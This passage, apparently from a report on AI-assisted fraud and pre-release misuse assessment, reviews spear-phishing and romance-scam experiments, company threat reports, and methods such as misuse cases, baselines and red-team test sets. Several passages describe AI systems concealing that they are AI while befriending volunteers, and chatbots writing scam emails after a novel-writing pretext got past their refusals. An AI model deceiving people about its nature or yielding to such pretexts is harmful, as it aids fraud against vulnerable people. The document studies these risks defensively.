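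The result that AI equals human experts comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly divided their volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group received ordinary phishing emails, another an email by human experts, and a third emails that an AI system had researched and written. The fourth received AI emails that a person could improve, and 56 per cent of that group clicked. A journal published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates.

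Groups of 25 are too small to show that the experts and the AI did equally well. The 95 per cent margin on a rate of 54 per cent is about 20 percentage points either way, so the experts could have been much better or much worse than the AI. The gap between 54 and 12 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to the recipient's projects and colleagues. All the volunteers had signed up to receive marketing emails as part of a study, which probably made them more likely than usual to click.

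In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) compared phishing emails written by software with those written by a person given the same material. The software searched the web for each email address, summarised up to five pages into a profile, and wrote an email from a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser. A senior security researcher did the same job by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The researcher's emails drew clicks from 24 per cent of recipients, compared with 10 per cent for the software's. The software used modest open-weight models that ran locally, so a leading model might have narrowed the gap.

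The headline estimate that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate is probably too high. All recipients of personalised emails had a public profile, but most recipients of generic ones did not, and the two groups may use email differently. As a check, Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have profiles. Averaged across three levels of public information, about 7 per cent clicked on the AI-written version and 5 per cent on the human one. The rate for personalised emails, counting only those delivered, was 10.4 per cent. On this fairer comparison, personalising emails multiplied the click rate by between about 1.5 and a little over 2. Each subgroup had only about 100 people, so the figures are rough.

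BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the team work, suggests that the true effect is larger than the experiment measured, because the staff had received training and a warning that fake emails were coming. But the university also set its spam filter to let all of the emails through, which no real attacker can count on, so the experiment may have overstated the effect.

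The price of the AI emails may matter more than their click rate. Each email cost about three cents and about one in ten got a click, so each click cost around 30 cents. The security researcher took 700 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. These results suggest that a criminal who wants to get into one particular company would still do better to write by hand, but that one who will take money from anybody has little reason to.

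Reuters (2025) asked six consumer chatbots for emails to defraud the elderly. Most refused when the purpose was plain, but all helped after some coaxing or a simple pretext, such as writing a novel about scammers. With Heiding, the reporters then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11 per cent of whom clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks. The test shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that work, but not that these work better than human-written ones, which no volunteers received. For scale, Reuters reports that employees fell for 5.8 per cent of the millions of test emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent in 2024.

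People who open a link may still refuse to enter their bank details, so clicks don't show how many would lose money, and none of these experiments could ethically measure that. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) recorded stated intentions rather than actual clicks. Participants in that survey read messages they knew were simulated and said whether they would open the link.

### When the system browses, sends and replies by itself

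A fraudster who uses a chatbot only to write emails still has to find victims, paste in their details, send the emails and handle replies. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that took over most of this work. It gave GPT-4o a search engine and a simple web browser, and compiled a profile of each target, usually from two to five sources. It then wrote and sent the email, and recorded who clicked. It could also revise its approach based on what had worked before. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases and wrong in 4 per cent.

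The language models never refused to research a target, although they sometimes needed careful prompting before they would write the email. People often look up a stranger's latest project before a meeting, so refusing would have annoyed many honest users. A model that would refuse to help with a whole fraud may not recognize its purpose when a user asks for one step at a time.

Once the tool sends the emails, the number of attempts depends more on the sender's budget than on their time. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. That figure is the top of a modelled range, not an observed result, and it assumes the attacker can recover the cost of building the tool.

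Replying to messages is harder to automate than sending them, because a conversation gives the victim many chances to notice something odd. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested automated replies in romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court someone for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. Twenty-two volunteers spent a week texting two partners on WhatsApp. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent.

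The agent ran on ordinary commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the software around them made it pass as a person. The agent waited a few minutes before answering, split long replies into several messages, added small typing errors and went offline at night. It kept summaries of earlier days so that it could ask, for example, how a job interview had gone. If the volunteer stopped replying, the agent checked whether they had said goodnight before it sent another message. One line in its instructions was enough to stop the models from disclosing that they were AI.

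On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (four people). Volunteers also said they trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

The study had so few volunteers that the gap in compliance rests on six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were also a weak comparison, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, because they were university recruits with six hours of training who texted as part of their jobs, not practised swindlers. Patience may explain much of the result, since software can pay attention to a stranger all day without getting bored. That advantage would carry over to a real fraud, although people would resist a request to send money more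 than a request to try an app.

### What scammers do with it now

Real scammers seem to automate less than these experiments show is possible. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into compounds in Southeast Asia. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 described using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in rough drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages including Arabic and Portuguese, and had it suggest replies based on the chat history. Some operations used face-swapping in short video calls meant to convince victims that the scammer was who they claimed to be.

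None of the insiders reported an operation that had automated the whole scam. They said the main reason was that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model through its API. Managers also kept the final stage, taking the money, for their most experienced people. API prices have fallen a great deal since those interviews, so cost may no longer be an obstacle.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that very probably worked from Cambodia, and probably from in or around the border town of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to write dating profiles, translate chats with victims and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. Some posed as police officers and demanded that people pay fines for crimes they hadn't committed. Others used the same accounts for office work, including records of the workers' debts. OpenAI estimates from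 the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it doesn't know how much money they took.

In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stressed that groups that misuse AI typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models for different jobs. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might seem livelier and less obviously foreign. ChatGPT helped them with the wording, but they had to get the fake trading site, bank accounts and stolen photographs elsewhere, so a company that bans their AI accounts removes only one source of help.

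Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas in which the company had disrupted misuse of Claude since December 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, used the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. That could mean that safeguards on those models worked, that criminals saw no need to use the models, or that Anthropic failed to spot the cases.

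Every report of this kind has the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic can describe only the misuse they detect, they choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in appearing vigilant. Although their reports are good evidence of how criminals use chatbots, they are a very poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

### Fraud worked before AI

Sceptics can argue, with some good evidence, that AI adds little because swindlers were doing well without it. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, according to figures that Heiding and colleagues cite, and ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that period. The scam compounds built an enormous business on scripts and forced labour. In the only large experiment that gave a human and a machine the same information, the human got more than twice as many clicks per email.

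That argument is about how well each attempt works and leaves out the price and the skill required. Czybik and colleagues cite an industry estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but accounts for 66 per cent of data breaches. If that is even roughly right, the most damaging kind of phishing was rare because it took effort, and that effort now costs three cents. A personalised email that works less than half as often as an expert's still adds a serious risk when the sender could never have afforded the expert.

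Loss figures can't yet show how much AI adds to fraud. Americans over 60 lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data reported by Reuters, but that total includes fraud committed without AI. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the messages they received, so they can't report it, and many never report the fraud at all. Even when a scammer used a chatbot, the victim might have lost the same money to a message the scammer wrote unaided.

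An estimate of AI's contribution would need the share of losses in which scammers used AI and the share of those losses that would not have happened without it, and nobody has either number. With invented values of 40 and 25 per cent, AI would account for about $490 million of the $4.9 billion. With 80 and 50 per cent, the figure would be nearly $2 billion. The threat reports are compatible with both pairs of values.

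Sudden increases are also hard to interpret. Reuters reports that phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over rose more than eightfold in 2024. Chatbots are unlikely to explain such a steep rise in a single year, because they were already widely available throughout 2023. A change in how people file complaints, or in how officials classify them, could produce such a rise.

Defenders can use the same models, which could offset some of the harm. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would be too unreliable to use, yet it would have had a 15 per cent chance of making no mistakes on those 18.

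Comparing fraud losses across languages might test the sceptics' view better than national totals do. Someone in a scam compound who knew no Portuguese used to need a translator to court a Brazilian by text, and can now use AI instead. If AI adds much to fraud, losses should have risen fastest among speakers of languages that foreign scammers used to write badly. A rise at the same pace everywhere would strengthen the sceptics' case.

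## Assessing what a system lets people do before release

Counts of abuse and fraud losses come too late to help a company decide whether to release something. Before release, its staff have to work out what the product will make easy and for whom, and then test their reasoning. The seven steps below combine methods from software security, product design and AI safety:

1. List every feature that the release adds or changes.
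2. Work out what each feature lets people do, alone and together with others.
3. Name the people likely to misuse the product and the people they would target.
4. Estimate how much effort each misuse would take and how badly it would hurt someone.
5. Choose a baseline, so that it is clear what the release adds.
6. Test the product against the misuses on the list.
7. Decide whether to release, change or drop it, and write down what would reopen the decision.

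Suppose a social network with 20 million members plans to put an "Edit with AI" button on every photograph. Any member could press it, describe a change and post the result as a reply to the original. X launched a similar feature in December 2025.

### From features to uses

The list of features should be more specific than "AI photo editor." The release adds at least four features: a button on other people's photographs, a text box that takes any request, posting with one tap, and a notification to whoever posted the original. The list should also include existing features that the new ones will interact with, such as this network's option to search for people by school.

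A pre-release review can leave out features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) first mentions templates, shared prompts and faster generation, but its section on new safety challenges covers only more realistic pictures. The section should have covered shared prompts separately, because users on X had copied requests that worked for others. OpenAI may have considered them without publishing its conclusions.

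Davis's six mechanisms can serve as questions about the planned button:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it request? | A playful change, through a hint in the text box that reads "Make it fun!" |
| What does it demand? | An account and a typed instruction, but nothing from the person in the photograph |
| What does it encourage? | Editing other people's pictures, because the button is on them, and posting the result, because that takes one tap |
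| What does it discourage? | Keeping the result private, because saving it takes three taps |
| What does it refuse? | Requests that the safety filter recognises, such as those for nudity |
| What does it allow? | Everything else, including a black eye, wet trousers or a swastika armband |

The three conditions show who would be affected by these answers. Every member will perceive the new use on the first day, and anyone who can type a sentence has the dexterity for it. Legitimacy is harder to predict. A group of school friends may treat a humiliating edit as a joke, and an advertising campaign full of altered images of strangers would suggest that the network also sees such edits as jokes.

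Reviewers assessing a system before release can set aside any objection from the team that it designed the button for holiday snaps, because the members won't know what the designers had in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave designers' intentions out when they judge whether a design is harmful, partly because intentions are hard to establish.

Combinations of features need a separate check. With eight features, a team can discuss all 28 pairs in an afternoon, but probably not all 56 groups of three. Here the pairs alone reveal plenty of risks. The button and one-tap posting together let a member put a degrading picture where the target's friends will see it, and the school search helps a bully find classmates to use the button on.

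### Misusers and targets

Software engineers often describe a product through *use cases*, short accounts of how someone uses it to reach a goal. Around 2000, the Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed adding *misuse cases*, which do the same for a hostile user. In their diagrams, ordinary uses are white ovals, misuses are black ovals, and arrows show which misuse threatens which use.

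One misuse case for the button might read: "A 15-year-old who has fallen out with a classmate opens the classmate's profile, presses the button, asks for a picture in which the classmate has wet himself, and posts it under the original. This takes less than a minute. The classmate gets a notification but can't remove the reply." This much detail makes the missing control obvious, which an entry such as "bullying" would not.

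Security testers traditionally look for ways to make a system do what its owner forbids, so they would find nothing wrong when a bully uses it without breaking in. In 2019 Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, called for *abusability testing*, which looks for ways to hurt people with a product that works as designed.

No team can write a misuse case for everything. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, describe the possible malicious uses of general-purpose AI as almost endless. They suggest several sources for finding the ones worth testing, including experts in different fields, past misuse of related technology, published lists of risks, policymakers' concerns and the threat models that security engineers use. For the button, a team looking at past incidents would immediately find undressing and humiliation. A caseworker in a women's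 refuge might add a case that no engineer had thought of, such as a violent man having a picture altered to "prove" that his wife is having an affair.

Targets are easy to overlook because many of them aren't customers. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) recommends considering how vulnerable each affected person is and how much control they have over the system. By those criteria, the worst-placed target of the button may be someone in the background of another member's photograph. If that person has no account, they receive no notification and have no way to object.

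### Do tools help developers foresee harm?

Several research groups have built software to help teams that run out of ideas about possible harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that works beside the window in which a developer writes prompts. The tool shows news reports of related incidents and lists possible uses and harms that a language model generates, with a separate tab for misuse.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. Each participant listed possible harms of an email summariser without help, then used a randomly assigned aid while considering a classifier of toxic text, and finally listed possible harms of an article summariser without help. Those who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first. Those who had used a simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used a written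 guide listed 0.1 fewer. Both versions also led people to think more about deliberate misuse than the guide did.

Longer lists aren't necessarily better. Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings that noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality, for better or worse. The final exercise also took place in the same session as the training, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the participants' next project.

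Teams usually carry out reviews. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, with and without AI help. The help improved assessments of a chatbot companion but did little for those of a system that allocates donated kidneys, where the task required specialist knowledge. A photo editor is closer to the chatbot in this respect. Participants used the AI more for sorting harms and planning responses than for thinking of harms, and Govers and colleagues recommend that it offer hints only when a team is stuck.

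Their workshops also used *empathy mapping*, which needs no software. A team chooses a person whom the product affects and writes down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Each team in the workshops chose one person they could relate to and one they couldn't. For the button, a team of engineers in their thirties might choose a colleague and a 13-year-old.

Past incidents offer another way in, if a team can find the relevant ones. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, match a new product against 2,034 recorded incidents. Their original model scores each incident as

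*score* = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β*s* + *b*)

where each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature, such as the type of output or the group of users, and 0 if they don't. The similarity between the two written descriptions is *s*, the weights β and the constant *b* come from training, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1.

This formula adds up matches one by one, so it gives no extra weight to a pair of features that are dangerous only together. The model also allows only one value per feature, which is awkward for a button that takes both a picture and a sentence. A team should therefore use the ranking to decide what to read, and look for dangerous combinations itself.

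In a study of 21 people, participants' diagrams and comments suggested that they considered more risks and relied more on evidence when using RiskLens. The ranking also beat a generic one in 86 per cent of comparisons, but a language model judged them and people checked only a sample. Like the other two studies, this one measured the quality of lists and discussions. In a stronger test, teams would review products before launch, seal their predictions, and compare them with the complaints a year later.

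### Effort and severity

A team can now estimate how far the button would reduce the effort of each misuse. Three of the misuse cases might come out like this:

| Misuse | Effort now | Effort with the button | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil humiliates a classmate | An evening with an editing app | Under a minute | High, because the whole school may see it |
| A violent man fabricates "proof" of an affair | Several hours | A few minutes | Very high, because it may lead to an assault |
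| A stranger makes a politician look silly | A few minutes | Under a minute | Usually low |

The politician may well attract the most edits, but the pupil and the violent man deserve more of the team's time, because in their cases the button removes most of the work from an act that can do lasting damage. The low agreement among Farsight's raters suggests that one person's severity scores aren't very reliable. Several people should score the cases separately and then discuss those they differ on most, preferably with someone who has worked with victims.

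### Choosing a baseline

A company may judge a release's risk differently depending on what it compares the release with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. Possible baselines include human performance, technology from an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. For a consumer product, the main choice is between the product's previous version and tools people can already get elsewhere.

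*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, from historical rates, past cases and expert advice, and only then estimating what AI adds. The same order suits the button. Suppose moderation records show that members now post 400 humiliating edits a month, all made with outside apps. The team expects that after the launch they would post 1,500 made with the button and 100 made elsewhere. It could describe the marginal risk in three ways:

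- Compared with the previous product, which had no editor, the button adds 1,500 pictures a month.
- Compared with the best free app, it adds nothing, because anyone can already make these pictures.
- Comparing the total with and without the launch, it adds 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 pictures a month.

If the team blocked any feature that adds more than 1,000 such pictures, it would approve the button based on the comparison with free apps and block it based on either of the other two. The comparison with free apps is misleading because it covers only what people could do, not how many more of them would do it. The comparison with the previous product has a smaller error because it includes 300 pictures that people would have made anyway. The team needs the change in the total, although it depends on the least certain forecast.

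A year later, comparison with the previous product may become the more lenient test. An upgrade that makes the edits more convincing and increases the harm by 15 per cent may look acceptable compared with last year's version, but five such upgrades would double the harm (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" pattern, in which the total rises unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a similar danger when companies measure new models against the riskiest ones already available.

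The reference point for judging the risks of OpenAI's image generators has changed between releases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) warns that greater realism than in versions 1.0 and 1.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes. The September card for version 2.5 repeats the warning in almost the same words, but compares the model with 2.0. Neither card estimates how much more convincing the pictures have become since OpenAI's first image models.

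Competitors' products can lower a company's standard for release further. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. These frameworks concern severe harms such as biological weapons, and the reasoning has some force when a determined person needs only one unguarded model. It is much weaker for the button, because putting the same ability in front of 20 million more people creates new misusers. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can judge their rivals' safeguards accurately.

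The team could make its chosen baseline harder to abuse in two ways. It could report the change against both the last version and a fixed date before the network had any AI editing, which would expose a slow rise. It could also report numbers of people or pictures alongside percentages because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

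### Red teams, test sets and previews

Goldstein and Sastry divide the evidence about a malicious use into three stages: *plausibility* (whether the system can do it at all), *performance* (how well it does it), and *observed use* (whether people really use it that way). Red teamers' attacks mainly provide evidence about plausibility.

The testers the company recruits affect which problems it finds. Employees know the system best, but they may share one another's blind spots, or play down problems if they think the company is determined to launch. Outside contractors bring wider expertise, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking up if the company misrepresents their findings. Goldstein and Sastry therefore also propose that a third party, such as a government institute, organise the testing. For the button, the company could cheaply add a teacher and a refuge caseworker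 to a team of engineers.

A red team's best attacks can become an *adversarial test set*, a fixed collection of hostile requests that the company reruns on every new version. This lets the company compare versions, but the set can't include tricks that people invent later. It also doesn't show how often misuse will happen. OpenAI cautions in both of its 2026 image cards that its test prompts don't reflect how often such requests arise in real traffic.

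A system that blocks every hostile request in testing can still fail after release. If each hostile request has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that *n* independent requests are all blocked is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. So a team that tries 300 hostile edits and sees every one blocked can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If members type 100,000 similar requests in the first month, as many as 1,000 pictures could get through. This assumes the members are no more inventive than the testers.

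A limited preview provides some early evidence of how people use a system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial of the image generator and found about 3,500 pictures of public figures. Some of these pictures came from prompts that did not name the person shown, so reviewing the prompts alone would have missed them. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that removed such pictures after generation.

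Previews are less useful for finding malicious use. OpenAI gave its prototype to a small number of users, some of whom it described as trusted, and people who know a company is watching may behave better than the public. Previews also raise an ethical problem, because the members who try the photo button have agreed to a trial but the classmates whose pictures they edit have not.

### OpenAI's review of image generation in GPT-4o

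OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025), released with ChatGPT's new image generator, is one of the clearest published examples of reasoning from features to risks. It names three abilities that set the generator apart from the company's earlier DALL·E models: transforming uploaded pictures, producing images that looked like photographs, and following detailed instructions, including instructions to put readable text in an image. OpenAI wrote that these abilities could create new risks "alone and in new combinations", and gave as examples altered photographs that harm the people in them and diagrams for making weapons.

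OpenAI then tested the product with prompts from three sources. Outside red teamers attacked it by hand, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. Software generated thousands more conversations, some with uploaded images. A third set imitated everyday use. For each set, OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing forbidden output and how often it avoided refusing permitted requests, so a product that blocked everything would have failed on the second measure.

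Several launch decisions applied to particular uses:

- Users could not edit uploaded photographs of realistic children, although they could generate pictures of imaginary ones.
- They could generate pictures of adult public figures, which OpenAI had tried to prevent entirely in DALL·E, but public figures could opt out.
- The system refused requests to imitate the style of a living artist.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained why the company had moved away from blanket refusals. After a launch, staff always discovered uses they hadn't imagined, and broad bans deprived users of small pleasures to prevent hypothetical disasters. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests such as "make this person heavier", and the refusal implied that being heavier was offensive.

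The social network in the example couldn't copy that decision without considering who is in the picture and who will see the result. Someone who uses ChatGPT to make a person look heavier sees the result privately and may be editing a picture of themselves. Even with the same model, the same request made under a classmate's photograph on the network would produce a public taunt.

The addendum leaves gaps at other steps. OpenAI described the risks as marginal and compared them with those of its own earlier models, but did not estimate what the generator added to the tools people already had. It published no estimate of how many people would attempt each misuse. Although it had warned about combinations, it reported test results by type of content, such as erotic or violent images, so the results don't show whether photorealism and uploads were riskier together. It also said the everyday test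 set was made up of text prompts, which would provide little evidence about edits to uploaded photographs.

OpenAI has since filled some of these gaps. Its safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include analyzing the uploaded picture and the request together, a method suited to catching edits that are harmful only because of who is in the photograph. For the 2025 launch, OpenAI had run no severe-risk evaluations beyond those for GPT-4o itself. In April 2026, it asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures from Images 2.0, and the expert judged a few accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI then adopted the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability.

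### Deciding about the button

On the invented figures, the network shouldn't launch the button as planned. It would add about 1,200 humiliating pictures a month, and the misuse cases show that much of the danger comes from the choices to put the button on other people's photographs and to post the result beneath them.

Suppose the team allowed edits only to pictures that members had uploaded themselves. A bully could still save a classmate's picture and upload it again, but many wouldn't bother. If the team expected a total of 550 harmful pictures a month under this rule, the button would add 150 to the present 400. The team would have to use its judgment to decide whether that is acceptable, considering what members gain from the editor and how severe the remaining cases are.

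The written decision should list the conditions for reopening it. For this network, they might be an extension to video, the return of editing on other people's photographs, or more than 200 complaints in a month. Without such a list, a later team could quickly restore the original design and assume the old approval still applied.

### What reviews miss

Boyarskaya and colleagues borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke to describe harms that look predictable only in hindsight. They examined 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. Some authors blamed any misuse on future engineers or users and ignored how their own methods made it possible. Others said their work would do no ethical or social harm. Checklists don't fully solve this problem, because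 they tend to be general and can narrow people's attention to the harms they list.

Researchers wrote these paragraphs because they were required to, so product teams with access to user data may do better. But product teams face an older problem, which Boyarskaya and colleagues describe with a quotation from David Collingridge's work on controlling technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Moving the button is easy before launch. Once millions of people use it every day, the team will have much better evidence about whether to move it, but moving it will annoy users.

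Forecasts of malicious use rest on weak evidence, even when reviewers have thought of the possible misuses. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which adding the words "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, so a misuse that fails in testing may succeed with a different prompt. The likelihood of misuse also depends on the skills, resources and intentions of people who avoid being studied. Evidence of what they do arrives after release and over-represents those who get caught. Reviewers can therefore establish that a misuse is possible with much more confidence than they can predict how common it will be.

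Records of past incidents allow a rough check on which risks companies anticipate. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They sorted both into 24 types of risk and found that in 950 cases, about half, the company had not disclosed the relevant type either before the incident or in its next regular filing. For fraud, scams and manipulation, the undisclosed share was 42 per cent, and most of those incidents involved a user or another outsider misusing the system.

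Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in companies' disclosures fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Incidents were matched to disclosures generously, so a general warning about fraud counted even if the company had not foreseen the particular scheme.

These figures cover what companies tell investors, which is a poor guide to what their safety teams know. A company must disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would care about it, so it may have carefully studied a harm to third parties and left it out. The sample also excludes companies that don't file with the regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Earlier work by Rao and colleagues, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. It compared incidents with model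 cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

### Auditing every new affordance

Something has to prompt a company to carry out a careful review. Sharkey and colleagues propose auditing any decision to expand the affordances available to an AI system. They also propose releasing systems in stages, for example to trusted researchers first and the public last, with an audit before each stage. The audits would become more demanding as a system's capabilities and affordances grew, and both internal and external auditors would have the power to carry them out.

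The proposal is valuable because it applies even when no new model is released. It would have covered X's edit button and OpenAI's outbound phone calls, both of which let people use existing models in new ways.

Taken literally, though, the rule covers far too much. Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances, so every new customer expands them. Even if only product changes counted, a company that made 200 a year and spent two weeks auditing each would need 400 weeks of work, or about nine full-time auditors. Some of those audits would cover trivial changes, such as new fonts. Sharkey and colleagues were writing about extreme risks and deliberately put safety ahead of cost, which makes more sense for a system that might help someone build a weapon than for a photo editor.

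A short screening of every change could identify the ones that need a full audit. An audit might be compulsory if a change lets the product take in material about people other than the user, send its output to other people, act with less human involvement, or do something that a safeguard used to block. The photo button meets the first two conditions, while a new font would meet none. Screening would take little effort, but the screeners would need enough independence to delay a launch, because they would face the same pressure as an in-house red team.

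The proposal is supported only by argument and includes no trial showing that such audits reduce harm. It is also incomplete for assessing misuse by people, because its definition covers the resources available to the system, while what users can do depends on what they know and what they think is acceptable. Grok's surge followed its owner's jokes more closely than it followed the button. An advertising campaign for a photo editor that shows people altering pictures of strangers should therefore prompt a review, just as a new feature would.

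## Limiting what a product lets people do

Besides launching or dropping its planned edit button, the social network could keep it off other people's photographs, block cruel requests, slow down posting, or label every edited picture. Some of these measures restrict use more firmly than others. If the button doesn't appear on other people's photographs, a bully can't use it on them, but a bully can reword a blocked request or ignore a label.

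The table lists seven kinds of limit, roughly from the firmest to the weakest.

| Measure | Example | What someone must do to get the harmful result anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature out | No editing of other people's photographs | Use another product or do the work by hand |
| Offer presets | A menu of actors' voices, with no way to add one | Use another product |
| Restrict inputs | No uploads that contain a realistic face | Get an upload past the check, or do without the photograph |
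| Require proof of consent | A set sentence in the speaker's own voice | Fake the proof |
| Filter requests and outputs | A classifier that blocks nude pictures | Keep trying until something gets through |
| Add friction | A charge, a delay or a monthly allowance | Pay, wait or come back later |
| Mark outputs | An invisible watermark | Nothing, because the product has already made the picture |

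The order is approximate, because much depends on how well a company carries out each measure. For example, some of the voice products that Consumer Reports tested accepted a ticked box as proof of consent, which is a weaker barrier than a decent filter.

Leaving out a feature stops abuses that nobody predicted, because it does not rely on recognising harmful requests as a filter does. For the same reason, it also stops harmless uses. Because OpenAI offered only preset voices, fraudsters could not use the product to copy someone's voice, but neither could a patient who wanted her own voice back. Many products combine several limits. For example, Sora 2 restricted uploads of people and required consent for cameos.

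None of the seven measures changes the model's abilities. Removing an ability requires changing the model itself, for instance by keeping certain pictures out of its training data.

### DALL·E 2 and photographs of people

OpenAI tried several of these limits on DALL·E 2, an image generator it began showing to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. DALL·E 2 could redraw part of a picture or produce variations on it, so OpenAI had to decide whose pictures people could upload.

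At first, OpenAI relied partly on users' cooperation to limit misuse of DALL·E 2. It asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). Jang believed that this had helped to limit harm, which is plausible for a small group of invited people.

By July, when it began inviting a million people to use DALL·E, OpenAI had started blocking uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of a public figure, according to its announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI said it did this to prevent deceptive content. In KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, an interview published that September, the OpenAI researcher Lama Ahmad also described the upload ban as a way to combat misinformation and disinformation. But the ban covered other abuses too, since someone who can't upload a classmate's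 photograph can't use the product to undress or mock the classmate in it.

Two months after the July announcement, OpenAI lifted the ban. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes the company's reasons. Users missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to help patients visualise results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI said that its filters had got better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, and that it had new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

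The company's rules still prohibited uploading pictures of people without their consent, but PetaPixel could not see how OpenAI would enforce this. A filter can recognise nudity in a finished picture, but it can't tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph is the user's sister, who agreed to the upload, or a stranger who didn't. OpenAI had therefore removed a limit that worked without any information about consent, and was relying on a rule that required it.

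Later in the month that it reversed the ban, OpenAI dropped DALL·E's waiting list. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that more than 1.5 million people were by then making over two million images a day. OpenAI's announcements from those weeks don't include any count of how people used the new upload feature, so they don't show whether the better filters made up for lifting the ban.

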